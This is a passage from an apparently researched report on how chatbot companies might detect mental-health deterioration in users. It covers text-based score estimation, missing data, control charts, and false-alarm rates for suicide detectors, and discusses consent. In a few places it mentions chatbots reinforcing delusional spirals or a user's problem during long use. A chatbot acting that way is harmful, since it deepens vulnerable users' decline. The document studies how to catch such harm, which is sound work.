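| LMIQ | 2.98 | 3.08 | 78% |
| LMIQ, also reading earlier sessions | 2.96 | 2.71 | 70% |
| Best trained text model | 2.59 | 3.06 | 83% |
| No-change baseline | 3.90 | 2.48 | 0% |

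The no-change baseline predicts the same score at every session without using the text. All nine configurations were better than this baseline at estimating the score for a single session, but worse at estimating the size of a change. The best of them, LMIQ with earlier sessions, had an error of 2.71 points in estimating change, compared with 2.48 for the baseline.

The baseline is hard to beat because most people change little from one session to the next. The average change was 2.48 points, less than any method's error on a single session. A method can also do well on single sessions by recognising which clients are generally more depressed, since 77% of the variation in scores was between clients' courses of therapy rather than within them. Predicting each client's own average score at every session would be off by only 1.70 points, but would never show a change.

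The no-change baseline is useless as a monitor because it never sends an alert. The methods did better at telling whether a large change was for better or worse. Without earlier sessions, they were right 72 to 84% of the time, while the best rule that ignored the conversation was right 56% of the time. So the text contains some information about change. But this test covered only changes already known to be large, and a monitor would first have to find those changes. In the Qwen test set, only 229 of the 2,952 changes between sessions were large and for the worse.

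Results for whole courses are more relevant to monitoring. Of the 58 clients in the Qwen test set who ended at least 5 points worse than they began, the methods detected 24 to 53%, depending on the configuration. In the GPT-5.6 Luna set, the range was 15 to 39%.

The methods also missed most crossings of the cut-off of 10, above which a person probably has at least moderate depression. In the Qwen set, no method detected more than 30% of upward crossings or 33% of downward ones. In the Luna set, none detected more than 40% of either. A method detects a crossing only if it places both sessions on the correct side of the cut-off. Most of these sessions had scores within 3 points of the cut-off, and the methods placed each session near it correctly only 53 to 64% of the time. Missing a crossing may not matter much when the score has only moved from 9 to 10, so the poor results on worsening courses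 are more serious.

These results also show roughly how correlated the errors in two estimates are. If the errors were independent, the error in the estimated change would be about 1.4 times the error in a single session's estimate. In the seven configurations that read only the current session, the ratio was 1.0 to 1.2, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. If the errors in Ash's estimates were similarly correlated, the threshold for a reliable change would be 9 to 11 points.

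### Why reading earlier sessions flattened the estimates

When AIDA and LMIQ also read the client's earlier sessions, the average error of their estimated changes fell, but mainly because their estimates changed less. The standard deviation of LMIQ's estimated changes dropped from 3.9 to 2.3 points, while that of the real changes was 3.6. The correlation between estimated and real changes, already low at 0.39, fell to 0.30. Both methods also detected fewer crossings of the cut-off.

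When the model also reads the earlier sessions, most of the text it uses for the fifth session is the same as for the fourth, which keeps the two estimates close together. The transcript also retains old symptoms, so a client who now sleeps well may still have sleepless nights on record from the first session. When clients improved by about 7 points, LMIQ estimated an average improvement of 3.4 points without the earlier sessions and only 1.2 points with them.

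Including the earlier sessions reduced LMIQ's estimates of worsening less than its estimates of improvement, because new symptoms add to the record instead of contradicting it. When clients got much worse, the average estimated rise was 3.1 points without the earlier sessions and 1.7 with them. Underestimating improvement also makes deterioration harder to detect, because if a user's estimate stays high after a recovery, a later relapse will barely raise it.

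Better methods may avoid some of this. EmoTrack, from the same research team, learns how much weight to give the previous session, but it was not one of the five methods tested. Li and colleagues suggest training models to estimate change directly, which none of the five did. AIDA used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

### What simulated clients cannot show

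The simulation probably makes the task easier than it would be with real people. The client model produced both the conversation and its questionnaire answers from the same description of its symptoms, so the two matched closely. Real people hide things, forget them or talk about something else. The simulated client was also in counselling, where a counsellor asks about symptoms, whereas someone asking a chatbot for a recipe may never mention them.

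The results are hard to transfer in other respects. Each client combines one person's background with another's depression scores, and may behave in ways no real person would. The scores are based on measurements three months apart, but the clients were not told how much time passed between sessions. If a company compared scores every week, real changes would probably be smaller and harder to tell from noise. The average client was only mildly depressed, scoring about 6 of 24. Li and colleagues state that the benchmark does not establish clinical validity and that a method tested on it needs further testing before anyone uses it to monitor real people.

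Because the researchers fixed every score in advance, nothing the counsellor said could make the client better or worse. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can track a decline, but not whether it can detect one that the conversation helped to cause.

### Whether a transcript reveals a mental state

Morrin raises the more basic objection that a person's state may not be in the text at all. In one test message from Morrin's article, someone mentions losing a job and asks for a list of tall bridges. The writer could be suicidal or filling free time with photography.

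A larger model cannot solve this problem if it reads only the text. Suppose two users write the same messages, but their PHQ-9 scores are 8 and 20. Any method that reads only the text must give both users the same estimate, so its two errors will add up to at least 12 points. An estimate of 14, for example, would be 6 points off for each user. Part of the average error in the Ash study may have this cause, though no one has measured how much.

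In practice, two people rarely write the same thing for months, and a long record gives a model more chances to tell them apart. Questionnaires also depend on what people disclose. The contradictions that Claude Opus 4.8 found in the Ash data suggest that some people reveal more in conversation than on a form. That evidence is limited, because the model could see the scores it was checking and the conversations took place after the users had filled in the form. People who write little are still hard to assess with any method based on text.

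A model trained to predict questionnaire scores from text will also miss what the questionnaire misses. The lonely man who believes he has discovered a new law of physics scored 4 on the PHQ-9, so a model that predicted PHQ-9 scores perfectly would give him a 4 too. Detecting his decline would require a model trained on a different measure.

### Using the text to decide when to ask

A company could combine the two approaches by having a model read the conversations and sending a questionnaire only when the text suggests that someone is getting worse. Most users would then seldom see a form, and those who filled one in would supply their own score, so the company would not have to rely on an estimate that is off by 4 points. They could also clarify anything ambiguous they had written, and the form could include questions that the PHQ-9 lacks, such as those Morrin proposes about certainty and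 agitation.

Sending the questionnaire only to people the model flags would miss anyone whose decline doesn't show in their messages. If the model flagged 30% of the people who got worse, as the best method did with upward crossings in the Qwen set, and half of them answered, the system would confirm at most 15% of declines. A more sensitive model would catch more of them, and an unnecessary questionnaire takes only a few minutes, but more users would have to be asked to fill one out.

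A form sent only after a warning also leaves no earlier score for comparison. A PHQ-9 score of 15 shows that a user is doing badly now, but they may have scored 15 for years. And because the form is sent when the user's messages look worst, the next score will often be lower whatever the company does, so almost any response would seem to work.

Users may also notice that the form appears after gloomy messages and start to write differently. The company would then lose some of the information its estimates depend on.

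Giving every user the questionnaire at the start, and repeating it with a random sample at set times afterwards, would address some of these problems. The first score would be a baseline for later ones. The random sample would let the company estimate how many users had got worse without being flagged, which it cannot do if it questions only flagged users.

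## Irregular contact, missing baselines and users who disappear

A clinic's monitoring system depends on appointments. They determine when the next score will arrive and when treatment begins and ends, and patients can fill out an intake form at the first one. Chatbot users have no appointments, so a company would have to find a substitute for each of these functions.

### What appointments supply

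| | Therapy | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Usually a week or two, agreed in advance | Anything from minutes to months |
| Start | A first appointment, usually after a referral | The day someone first tried the chatbot, often for something else |
| End | A planned last session, or a missed one that the clinic notices | The user stops writing |
| Intake score | A questionnaire before treatment | None, unless the company asks for one |
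| Purpose | Treatment of a psychological problem | Mostly other things, and it can change mid-conversation |

What counts as a session is not obvious. The simplest definition is one chat thread, but some people keep a single thread going for months and others open five in an hour. A company could instead start a new session whenever a user has been silent for a set time. If someone writes at 9:00, 9:20, 10:30 and 10:40, that is two sessions under a thirty-minute rule but one under a two-hour rule. Companies can also force a session to end by capping the length of a chat. Morrin recalls that Microsoft did this temporarily with its Bing chatbot in 2023, because long chats were more likely to stray from the intended tone. A cap does not end contact, since the user can open a new chat a moment later.

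The intake score is harder to replace. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) write in *Remembering Is Not Enough* that many people begin with everyday questions and disclose sensitive concerns only once they trust the chatbot. They therefore simulated long histories of chatbot use in which the user's mental health crisis came after 30 ordinary sessions. If a company waits for such a disclosure before sending a questionnaire, it measures the baseline partway through the person's use of the chatbot and treats any harm up to that point as part of that person's normal state.

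Mental health apps are closer to a clinic in this respect. Ash invites users to complete the PHQ-9 before their first conversation, but Tieleman and colleagues report that most users do not complete it and that those who do are not a random sample.

### How much contact there is

For their simulations, Min and colleagues asked people to donate at least six months of conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The donated histories contained a median of 364 sessions per person, more than forty times as many as in an average course of NHS Talking Therapies. Over six months or more, that is at most about two sessions a day. The largest and smallest histories differed by 3,763 sessions. These people were probably more active than most users, because the study accepted only those who regularly discussed their everyday lives with a chatbot and had also asked it about health.

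Contact with a mental health app can be much briefer. Tieleman and colleagues started with 4,976 PHQ-9 scores from new Ash users but excluded about a fifth because the user had not finished the form or had exchanged fewer than 10 messages in the first week.

People quickly stop answering questions in health research apps. *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies* (Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues, 2020) combined data from eight American studies in which 109,914 participants completed surveys and other tasks on their phones. The median time between a participant's first and last task was 5.5 days, and participants typically did tasks on only two of those days.

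Two of the studies, on Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis, included some people referred by their clinicians. These people stayed for a median of 44 days, compared with 4 days for people with the same diseases who signed up on their own. Clinicians may have referred their most motivated patients, but people may also keep answering longer when a professional they know has asked them to. Chatbot users rarely have such a professional. Payment may also help, as the study with the longest overall stay (26 days) was the only one that paid participants.

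Studies can keep most of their participants. In *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns*, a study of depression, 67.6% of the 614 participants were still taking part after 43 weeks. A meta-analysis reported by HCPLive (2025) found that trials of depression and anxiety apps lose about the same share of participants as trials of face-to-face therapy, which lose roughly 17%. But people in a trial have agreed to take part for a set period, and researchers usually remind them to answer.

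Someone can also stop answering surveys without leaving. In the 614-person study, 44.6% of those who stopped completing surveys after eight weeks kept sharing data from their Fitbit activity trackers, for 42 weeks on average. Chatbot users might likewise ignore every survey but keep talking to the chatbot each night, and the company would then have only their messages to monitor.

Users' contact with chatbots may typically be short and irregular, but the worst reported cases involved extensive use. The 16-year-old in California sent thousands of messages, and the logs of the 19 people with delusional spirals were even longer on average. Such cases may be more likely to come to light because their records are so long. Still, they suggest that a monitor would often have plenty of text from the people at greatest risk, though it would lack a score from before the trouble began.

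### Why missing scores mislead

Missing scores do more damage when stopping is related to people's symptoms, as it was in the two trials of depression apps that Hamitouche and colleagues analysed. The half of participants who answered nothing after the first day had started out slightly more depressed than the others (14.4 against 13.9 on the PHQ-9). Among those who continued, people whose scores improved by at least 5 points kept filling in the PHQ-9 for a median of 70 days, compared with 49 days for the rest.

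Part of that gap may come from how the study classified participants. It compared each participant's first score with their last, so anyone who left early had less time to improve and was more likely to count as a non-improver. Some of them may have recovered later without recording it. But participants who answered more questionnaires also rated their own improvement higher, which is consistent with that gap.

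In an invented example, ten users all score 12 on the PHQ-9 when they start using a chatbot. Eight weeks later the company sends the form again, and six reply.

| What happened | Users | True score after eight weeks | Users who reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| No change | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Got worse | 3 | 18 | 1 |

The true average is 11.4, only 0.6 points better than at the start. But the six users who replied average 9, so the company sees an improvement of 3 points. It also sees deterioration in one of six users (17%), when the true rate is three in ten.

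A common fix is to reuse the last known score of anyone who does not reply. The four silent users would then count as still scoring 12, which brings the average to 10.2, closer to the true average. But the deterioration rate falls to one in ten, which is further from the true rate than before. In NHS Talking Therapies, the last known score comes from the last session the patient attended, but a chatbot user's last score may be months old.

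The company can only say that between one and five of the ten users got worse, because it doesn't know what happened to the four who did not reply. That range is too wide to show whether the chatbot is safe. A monitor that relied on the form would never send an alert for the two users who got worse and did not reply.

Clinics have missing scores too. In *Symptom Trajectories and Attendance in Face-to-Face and Online Psychiatric Follow-Up*, 10% of 120 patients dropped out of scheduled follow-up. Among those seen in person, 15% of depression scores were missing at the first session and 28% by the fourth. The missing scores were not random there either, but the clinic knew which patients had missed which session.

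### What silence can mean

A user who stops writing may have recovered, finished the project they needed help with or moved to another chatbot. They may also be too depressed to write, in hospital or dead. The company can't tell these cases apart because it sees only that the messages have stopped.

Research on dropout does not settle which explanation is most likely, because the pattern differs between settings. The least engaged group in the 614-person study scored 4 points higher on the PHQ-8 than the others. But *Association between depression severity, mental health recovery and dropout* found that patients in behavioural health care were less likely to leave if their depression was more severe. The patients most likely to leave included those who were focused on their goals and not dominated by their symptoms. Many of them may have left because they felt better.

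How unusual a silence is depends on the user's habits. If someone's conversations come at random times, the chance that any particular gap lasts at least a given time is:

chance = e^(−length of the gap ÷ the user's average gap)

If a user writes at random times but at a constant average rate, the chance that a given gap between messages lasts at least 14 days is about 0.1% for someone who writes every two days on average and 25% for someone who writes every ten. A two-week gap is therefore almost no evidence of a change in the second user. Real use comes in bursts, with busy weeks followed by quiet ones, so long gaps are more common than these estimates imply.

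*Predicting Dropout in Intensive Longitudinal Data* presents a joint model, which estimates how a person's mood ratings change over time together with their risk of dropping out. It predicted dropout accurately in simulations. A company could use such a model to ask for a score when a user seems likely to leave, but if the user left, it would still not know why.

### Scoring by date and by a person's own past

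Some of the problems with sessions disappear if a monitor organises its scores by date:

1. Divide the calendar into equal periods, for example two weeks, which is the period the PHQ-9 asks about.
2. Combine everything from one period into a single score, so that one long night does not outweigh several ordinary days.
3. Leave periods without data empty instead of repeating the previous score.
4. Record how much time separates any two scores, because a rise of 6 points in a month is more urgent than the same rise over a year.

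Since there is no archive of similar users, the obvious choice is to compare scores organised this way with the person's own past. The monitor collects scores during a baseline period, calculates their average and usual spread, and checks whether later scores fall outside that range. Someone who is always gloomy will therefore not trigger an alert just for being gloomier than other people.

People often turn to a chatbot for support during a bad week, so a baseline from their first days may show unusually high distress and hide later deterioration. Updating the baseline continually creates a different problem. Suppose a user's distress score rises by one point a month, and the monitor compares each month with the average of the previous three. The difference is always 2 points, even after a year in which the score has risen by 12, so the monitor can miss gradual deterioration.

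### A control chart, step by step

Control charts, which engineers developed to spot faults in factory production, are a more sensitive way to compare people with their own past. The version that psychologists have studied most uses an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), a running average in which recent ratings count more than old ones. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, set out the calculation:

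z = (new rating − baseline average) ÷ baseline SD

new EWMA = 0.9 × previous EWMA + 0.1 × z

control limit = 2.40 × √(0.1 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 0.55

The value z is the number of standard deviations a rating lies above the person's usual level. The weight of 0.1 means each new rating moves the average only a little. The factor of 2.40 sets how often the chart gives false alarms. If a person's state never changes, the first false alarm comes after 370 ratings on average, or about a year of daily ratings.

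Suppose a woman rates her distress every evening from 0 to 100. During the baseline period her ratings averaged 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and the EWMA starts at 0. Her next six ratings are these:

| Day | Rating | z | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 60 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 60 | 2.0 | 0.61 |

The EWMA crosses the limit of 0.55 on day 6, which triggers an alert. None of the six ratings is remarkable by itself, but all are above her average. A single terrible day, rated 70 and followed by a return to 40, would not have triggered an alert, because the EWMA would have reached only 0.30 before falling.

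The formula does not account for the time between ratings, so irregular answers change what it can detect. If she had given the same six ratings four days apart, the alert would have come on day 21. If she had skipped the two evenings when she felt worst, days 4 and 6, the EWMA would have ended at 0.30 with no alert. Schreuder and colleagues did not include missing ratings in their simulations, and they note that people may skip more ratings in some situations than in others, for example at weekends or in company.

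The simulation study also tested charts that take account of circumstances. People feel worse after an argument and usually better at weekends, and neither is a sign of illness. A context-sensitive chart compares a bad day with the person's earlier bad days, or a Saturday with earlier weekends. When circumstances had a strong effect on mood, these charts detected simulated depression up to 16 ratings sooner. They gave more false alarms when the simulation recorded some bad events wrongly. A chatbot might learn about an argument if the user mentions it, but it would have no record of arguments the user doesn't mention.

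### How well control charts have predicted relapse

The idea looked promising in a single patient. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* reanalyses the ratings of a man who reported his mood up to ten times a day for 239 days while he came off antidepressants. His depression returned suddenly around day 127. The chart of his restlessness crossed its limit on day 51, but the chart of how "down" he felt did not stay above its limit until day 139. A monitor that tracked only low mood would have given, at best, brief warnings before the relapse.

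*Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023) followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were stopping their antidepressants. They rated their restlessness five times a day for four months, and the first 28 days served as the baseline. Depressive symptoms returned in 22 of them.

Two later papers tested other warning signs. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023) examined emotions and repetitive negative thinking, and *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024) examined how much people's ratings varied. Both have the same patient numbers and rating schedule as Smit and Snippe, so the table below probably shows several analyses of one group rather than independent confirmations.

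| Warning sign | Flagged among the 22 who relapsed | Flagged among the 19 who stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| More restlessness | 68% | 26% |
| More worry and negative thoughts about oneself | 82% | 42% |
| More stress, irritation and restlessness combined | 45% | 11% |
| Greater variability in emotions or negative thinking | 23–36% | 0–16% |

The warnings often came early enough to act on. Of the 15 people who relapsed during or after a rise in restlessness, 10 had crossed their limit at least a month before relapsing. But the signs that detected the most relapses also flagged the most people who stayed well. Because these analyses tested several signs on one small group, the best results may partly reflect chance.

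The participants were also unusually diligent. Smit and Snippe excluded 28 of the 69 people who joined the original study, some because they had too few ratings or because it was unclear whether or when they had relapsed. The rest completed a median of 540 questionnaires, 88% of the total, and the study paid people who completed at least 80%. Few chatbot users would complete anywhere near that many in four months. In the 2023 analysis of several mental states, the results did not hold with fewer ratings per day.

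Results in bipolar disorder are weaker. In *Control charts for monitoring mood stability as a predictor of severe episodes*, charts of patients' mood scores gave advance warning of only about a third of manic and depressive episodes, and fewer than 10% of the alerts were correct. The researchers still saw some value in the charts because these episodes can be so damaging.

Phone sensors would avoid the need for ratings. *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis* (Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with more than 10,000 days of location data from 28 patients. The researchers expected patients to visit fewer places before and during depression and more around mania, but no measure of movement reached both 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Guth and colleagues also describe earlier work with the same patients, in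 which self-rated mood detected current episodes better than phone sensors did. In that work, personal control limits were no better than standard clinical cut-offs, so a personal baseline does not always improve on a fixed threshold.

### Early warning signals

Some researchers have looked for signs that appear before a person's average mood changes. *Critical slowing down as early warning* (2014) proposed that depression can begin and end at a tipping point. As a person nears that point, they would recover more slowly from ordinary upsets, so their moods would swing more widely and last longer. Someone who used to get over an argument by the evening might now brood on it for three days.

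To look for this, researchers collect several mood ratings a day and calculate their variance and autocorrelation within a moving window of, say, a few weeks. Variance is higher when ratings swing more widely. Autocorrelation, which measures how similar each rating is to the one before it, is higher when moods linger. A sustained rise in either counts as an early warning signal.

In *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, 37 people who were stopping antidepressants gave an average of 524 ratings each. The signals preceded only 32.9% of relapses, averaged across different methods of analysis, so a monitor based on them would miss about two in three. The signals were more common among people who relapsed than among those who stayed well, so the theory may be partly right.

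Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* that there is little support for using these signals in clinical psychology. One problem they describe is irregular data. In an early study, participants gave ten ratings a day but only on three days a week, and the gaps impaired the statistical models, which assume evenly spaced ratings.

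The gaps would be worse with chatbots and could produce false signals. Suppose the autocorrelation of someone's mood is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each additional day. It is then 0.5³, or about 0.13, between ratings three days apart. If this person starts writing every day instead of every third day, the measured autocorrelation rises from 0.13 to 0.5, even though their mood is as stable as before. Unless the calculation accounted for the time between ratings, heavier use would look like an approaching breakdown.

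Dablander, Pichler and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals*, add that early warning signals are very sensitive to noise and that whether they appear at all depends heavily on the system. Sensitivity to noise is a serious problem for scores estimated from conversations, because those scores have large errors. The theory also concerns sudden shifts between stable states, while harmful drift is gradual by definition.

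### What a personal baseline cannot replace

Control charts can show that a person has changed, but not whether they are recovering as expected. A user whose PHQ-9 score stays at 15 all year never crosses the chart's limits, but an expected recovery curve would show within months that a patient with those scores was not on track.

The chart can also send alerts about changes too small to matter. Suppose a person's baseline ratings average 20 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 3. If the ratings rise to 23 and stay there, the chart sends an alert on the eighth day, though 3 points may make no difference to that person's life. Someone with a standard deviation of 15 would have to get worse by 15 points to trigger an alert as quickly. A monitor could also require a minimum change in points, but someone would have to choose that minimum.

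Charts can also detect falling scores, which would matter for users who feel better as they get worse, like the man who thought he had discovered a new law of physics. But recovery lowers scores too. In Smit and Snippe's study, restlessness fell significantly in 11 of the 19 people who stayed well and in 7 of the 22 who relapsed, so an alert for every significant fall would have flagged more than half of those who stayed well.

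A company with millions of users could try to build its own expected curve by regularly collecting scores from many of them and averaging the scores of those who started at a similar level. But unlike a clinic's patients, these users would not share a treatment or a reason for coming, so the average would be a poor standard for any one of them.

The curve would also depend on which users kept replying. For the ten invented users, a curve based on the six who replied would fall from 12 to 9, while the true average fell only to 11.4. A user who followed the true average would appear to lag behind the curve, because many of the people doing as badly or worse had stopped replying.

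## False alarms when harm is rare, and consent to monitoring

Roughly 8% of therapy patients deteriorate, and most patients who trigger an alert do not end up worse off. False alerts would be a bigger problem for chatbot companies, because signs of serious trouble are much rarer among their users. A false alert in therapy may take up a few minutes of a session, but one about a chatbot user may lead a stranger to read private messages. The user may have agreed only to the terms of service.

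### How often users show signs of serious trouble

The most widely used figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show certain warning signs in a given week. The last column multiplies those shares by the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

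| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

Some users belong to more than one group. The 2026 update does not revise the shares, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 data for its estimate that more than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm.

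OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these figures a lot, and it does not report its detector's error rates. Suppose the detector found 90% of users who showed suicidal signs and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else. A measured share of 0.15% would then correspond to a true share of about 0.06%, because two thirds of the flagged users would be false positives. If the detector made no false positives but found only half the cases, the true share would be 0.30%.

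The figures also measure signs in conversations, not deterioration. Someone who has thought about suicide for years may mention it every week without getting worse. A man who uses a chatbot for spreadsheets may become depressed after his marriage ends and never show a sign of it in his conversations. The share of chatbot users who deteriorate is unknown, and so is the share whose conversations contribute to the decline.

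### What rarity does to a good detector

A hypothetical detector flags 90% of users who show suicidal signs (90% sensitivity) and 1% of those who do not (99% specificity). Among one million weekly users, 1,500 show the signs and 998,500 do not.

correct alerts = 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350

false alerts = 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

positive predictive value = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The detector also misses 150 people. With a billion weekly users, it would miss 150,000 people every week, while sending 1.35 million correct alerts and about 10 million false ones.

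The table shows how much of this comes from rarity and how much from the detector.

| What the detector looks for | Share affected | Specificity | Correct alerts per million people | False alerts per million people | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in therapy patients | 8% | 99% | 72,000 | 9,200 | 89% |
| Suicidal signs in chatbot users | 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
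| Signs of psychosis or mania in chatbot users | 0.07% | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| Suicidal signs in chatbot users | 0.15% | 85% | 1,350 | 149,775 | 0.9% |

The same detector's alerts would be correct nine times out of ten in a clinic and about one time in eight on a chatbot. No clinical method is as specific as this detector, though. The last row uses the 85% specificity that the statistical method would have reached at the counselling centre if it had flagged a fifth of the clients. In that row, fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. Specificity would have to be about 99.86% for half of the alerts about suicidal signs to be correct.

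False alerts also add up over time. If the detector checks everyone weekly and its mistakes are independent, a user who never shows any real sign of harm has a 41% chance of at least one false alert within a year. In practice, the detector would probably make repeated mistakes about the same people, such as a crime novelist or a nurse who asks about overdoses. Fewer users would then receive a false alert, but some would receive many.

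A monitor for ordinary deterioration would probably have a smaller share of false alarms, since more people get worse in some way over a few months than show suicidal signs in one week. But it would have to rely on scores estimated from conversations, which are much less accurate than this imaginary detector. Many of its correct alerts would also be about people who got worse because of a divorce or an illness that had nothing to do with the chatbot.

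### Ways to improve the odds

The obvious remedy is to check every flagged user again with a slower and better method. The second check is much easier because 12% of flagged users show real signs, compared with 0.15% of all users. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of the real cases and rules out 95% of the false ones. Of the 11,335 alerts per million users, 1,215 correct and 499 false ones would remain, raising the positive predictive value from 12% to 71%. However, the system would miss 285 people instead of 150.

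OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process of this kind, mainly for threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then read the surrounding messages, look for patterns over time and dismiss cases that seem low-risk. OpenAI does not report how many flags staff dismiss or how many of those dismissals are mistakes.

The second stage helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A reviewer who reads the same ambiguous message as the software may misread it in the same way. A questionnaire would supply new information, but many users would ignore it. Reviewing 11.3 million alerts a week at five minutes each would also take about 23,600 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up. A company would therefore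 probably need another automated check between the detector and the staff.

Waiting for repeated signals would reduce false alerts. If a system sent an alert only after flagging someone two weeks in a row, and false flags were independent, 100 of the 9,985 false alerts would remain. If 30% of the wrongly flagged people were flagged again the second week, about 3,000 would remain and the positive predictive value would be 29%. Either way, the system would miss anyone whose signs appear in only one of the two weeks, and a person in an acute crisis may die before the second week.

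OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to combine signals without waiting for a fixed period. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT uses them when a later conversation raises a related concern. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Raters gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

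These summaries cover only acute risks, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. These limits protect privacy, but they also make the summaries unsuitable for tracking someone who gets a little worse every month. A monitor for gradual harm would have to keep records for longer and include milder signs.

A company could also monitor only users who sign up for it. This would make consent much simpler, but a larger share of alarms would be correct only if the people who sign up are at higher risk than everyone else. If a random 10% of users opted in, the positive predictive value would stay at 12%, and the system would find 135 of the 1,500 users per million who show suicidal signs.

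The table compares these designs, starting from the same million users each time.

| Design | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| One check and a second stage | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 285 |
| Flags in two successive weeks, independent mistakes | 1,215 | 100 | 92% | 285 |
| Flags in two successive weeks, 30% of mistakes recur | 1,215 | 2,996 | 29% | 285 |
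| One check, 10% of users opt in at random | 135 | 999 | 12% | 1,365 |

The rows for successive weeks assume that people who show real signs do so in both weeks, which flatters that design.

The detector's alerts would be correct more often on mental health apps because more of their users are in distress. If 2% of an app's users showed suicidal signs, 65% of the alerts would be correct. But restricting monitoring to such apps would leave out everyone whose mental health worsens while using a general-purpose chatbot, including the many who may never have sought emotional support.

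### When a wrong alert is worse than a missed one

At a positive predictive value of 12%, there are 7.4 false alerts for every correct one, so responding to alerts is worthwhile only if the average benefit to a correctly flagged user is more than 7.4 times the average harm to a wrongly flagged one. With the second stage, that threshold falls to 0.4 times the harm. Whether the benefit is likely to exceed the threshold depends on the response to an alert.

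| Response | Harm if the alert is wrong | Harm if the system misses someone |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers more carefully | A slightly less direct answer | The chatbot may go on reinforcing the problem |
| The chatbot offers a questionnaire or helpline | An interruption, and a reason to write less openly | The person may not learn about the help |
| An employee reads the conversation | A stranger sees private messages | Nobody considers a stronger response |
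| The company tells a parent or friend | A needless scare, a secret revealed, or danger if the parent is abusive | People who could help do not know |
| The company calls the police | A frightening visit, possibly detention | Someone may die |

A detector may be good enough even if seven out of eight flags are wrong, as long as a flag only makes the chatbot answer more carefully. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary replies written with and without safety summaries, which suggests that wrongly flagged users lose little. But few people would accept seven mistaken police visits for each correct one.

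The number of false alerts worth accepting depends on how often responding to a correct alert prevents harm, not only on how much worse a death is than a mistaken phone call. Suppose telling a friend prevented serious harm in one of every 100 correctly flagged users. For each harm prevented, the company would also have told friends about 740 people who had shown no real sign. That might still be justified, but nobody knows whether the true rate is one in 100, and some contacts could make matters worse.

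A sensible system would therefore use a different threshold for each response. It could make the chatbot more careful at the first weak sign and require strong, confirmed evidence before telling anyone else.

### What patients and users agree to

Samira's questionnaires were part of her treatment, and she could dispute the results or refuse to fill in the next form. Her therapist had a professional duty to keep her answers confidential, with narrow exceptions such as serious danger to someone.

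A chatbot user has usually agreed only to terms of service, often to get help with something other than their mental health. Those terms may allow the company to scan messages for safety, but accepting them is very different from deciding to let the company estimate one's depression every two weeks, store the result and perhaps share it with someone.

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature comes closer to real consent, since adults choose in advance whom the company may alert. But an optional feature can achieve little if people do not know about it. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never heard about it from ChatGPT, and a colleague who opened a new account received no invitation to set it up. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

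The psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. Participants liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. A company could ask every new user to choose yes or no. This would probably reach far more people than a setting they have to find, and the company would not monitor anyone who refused.

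### The case for monitoring by default

Even a clear question would miss some of the people who most need help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Those who have never told anyone about these thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact.

According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), 29-year-old Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. Her chats recorded a decline that a questionnaire would have missed if it relied on her telling her therapist the truth.

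A company that does not look for harm may also miss it across its whole user base. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material but not for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

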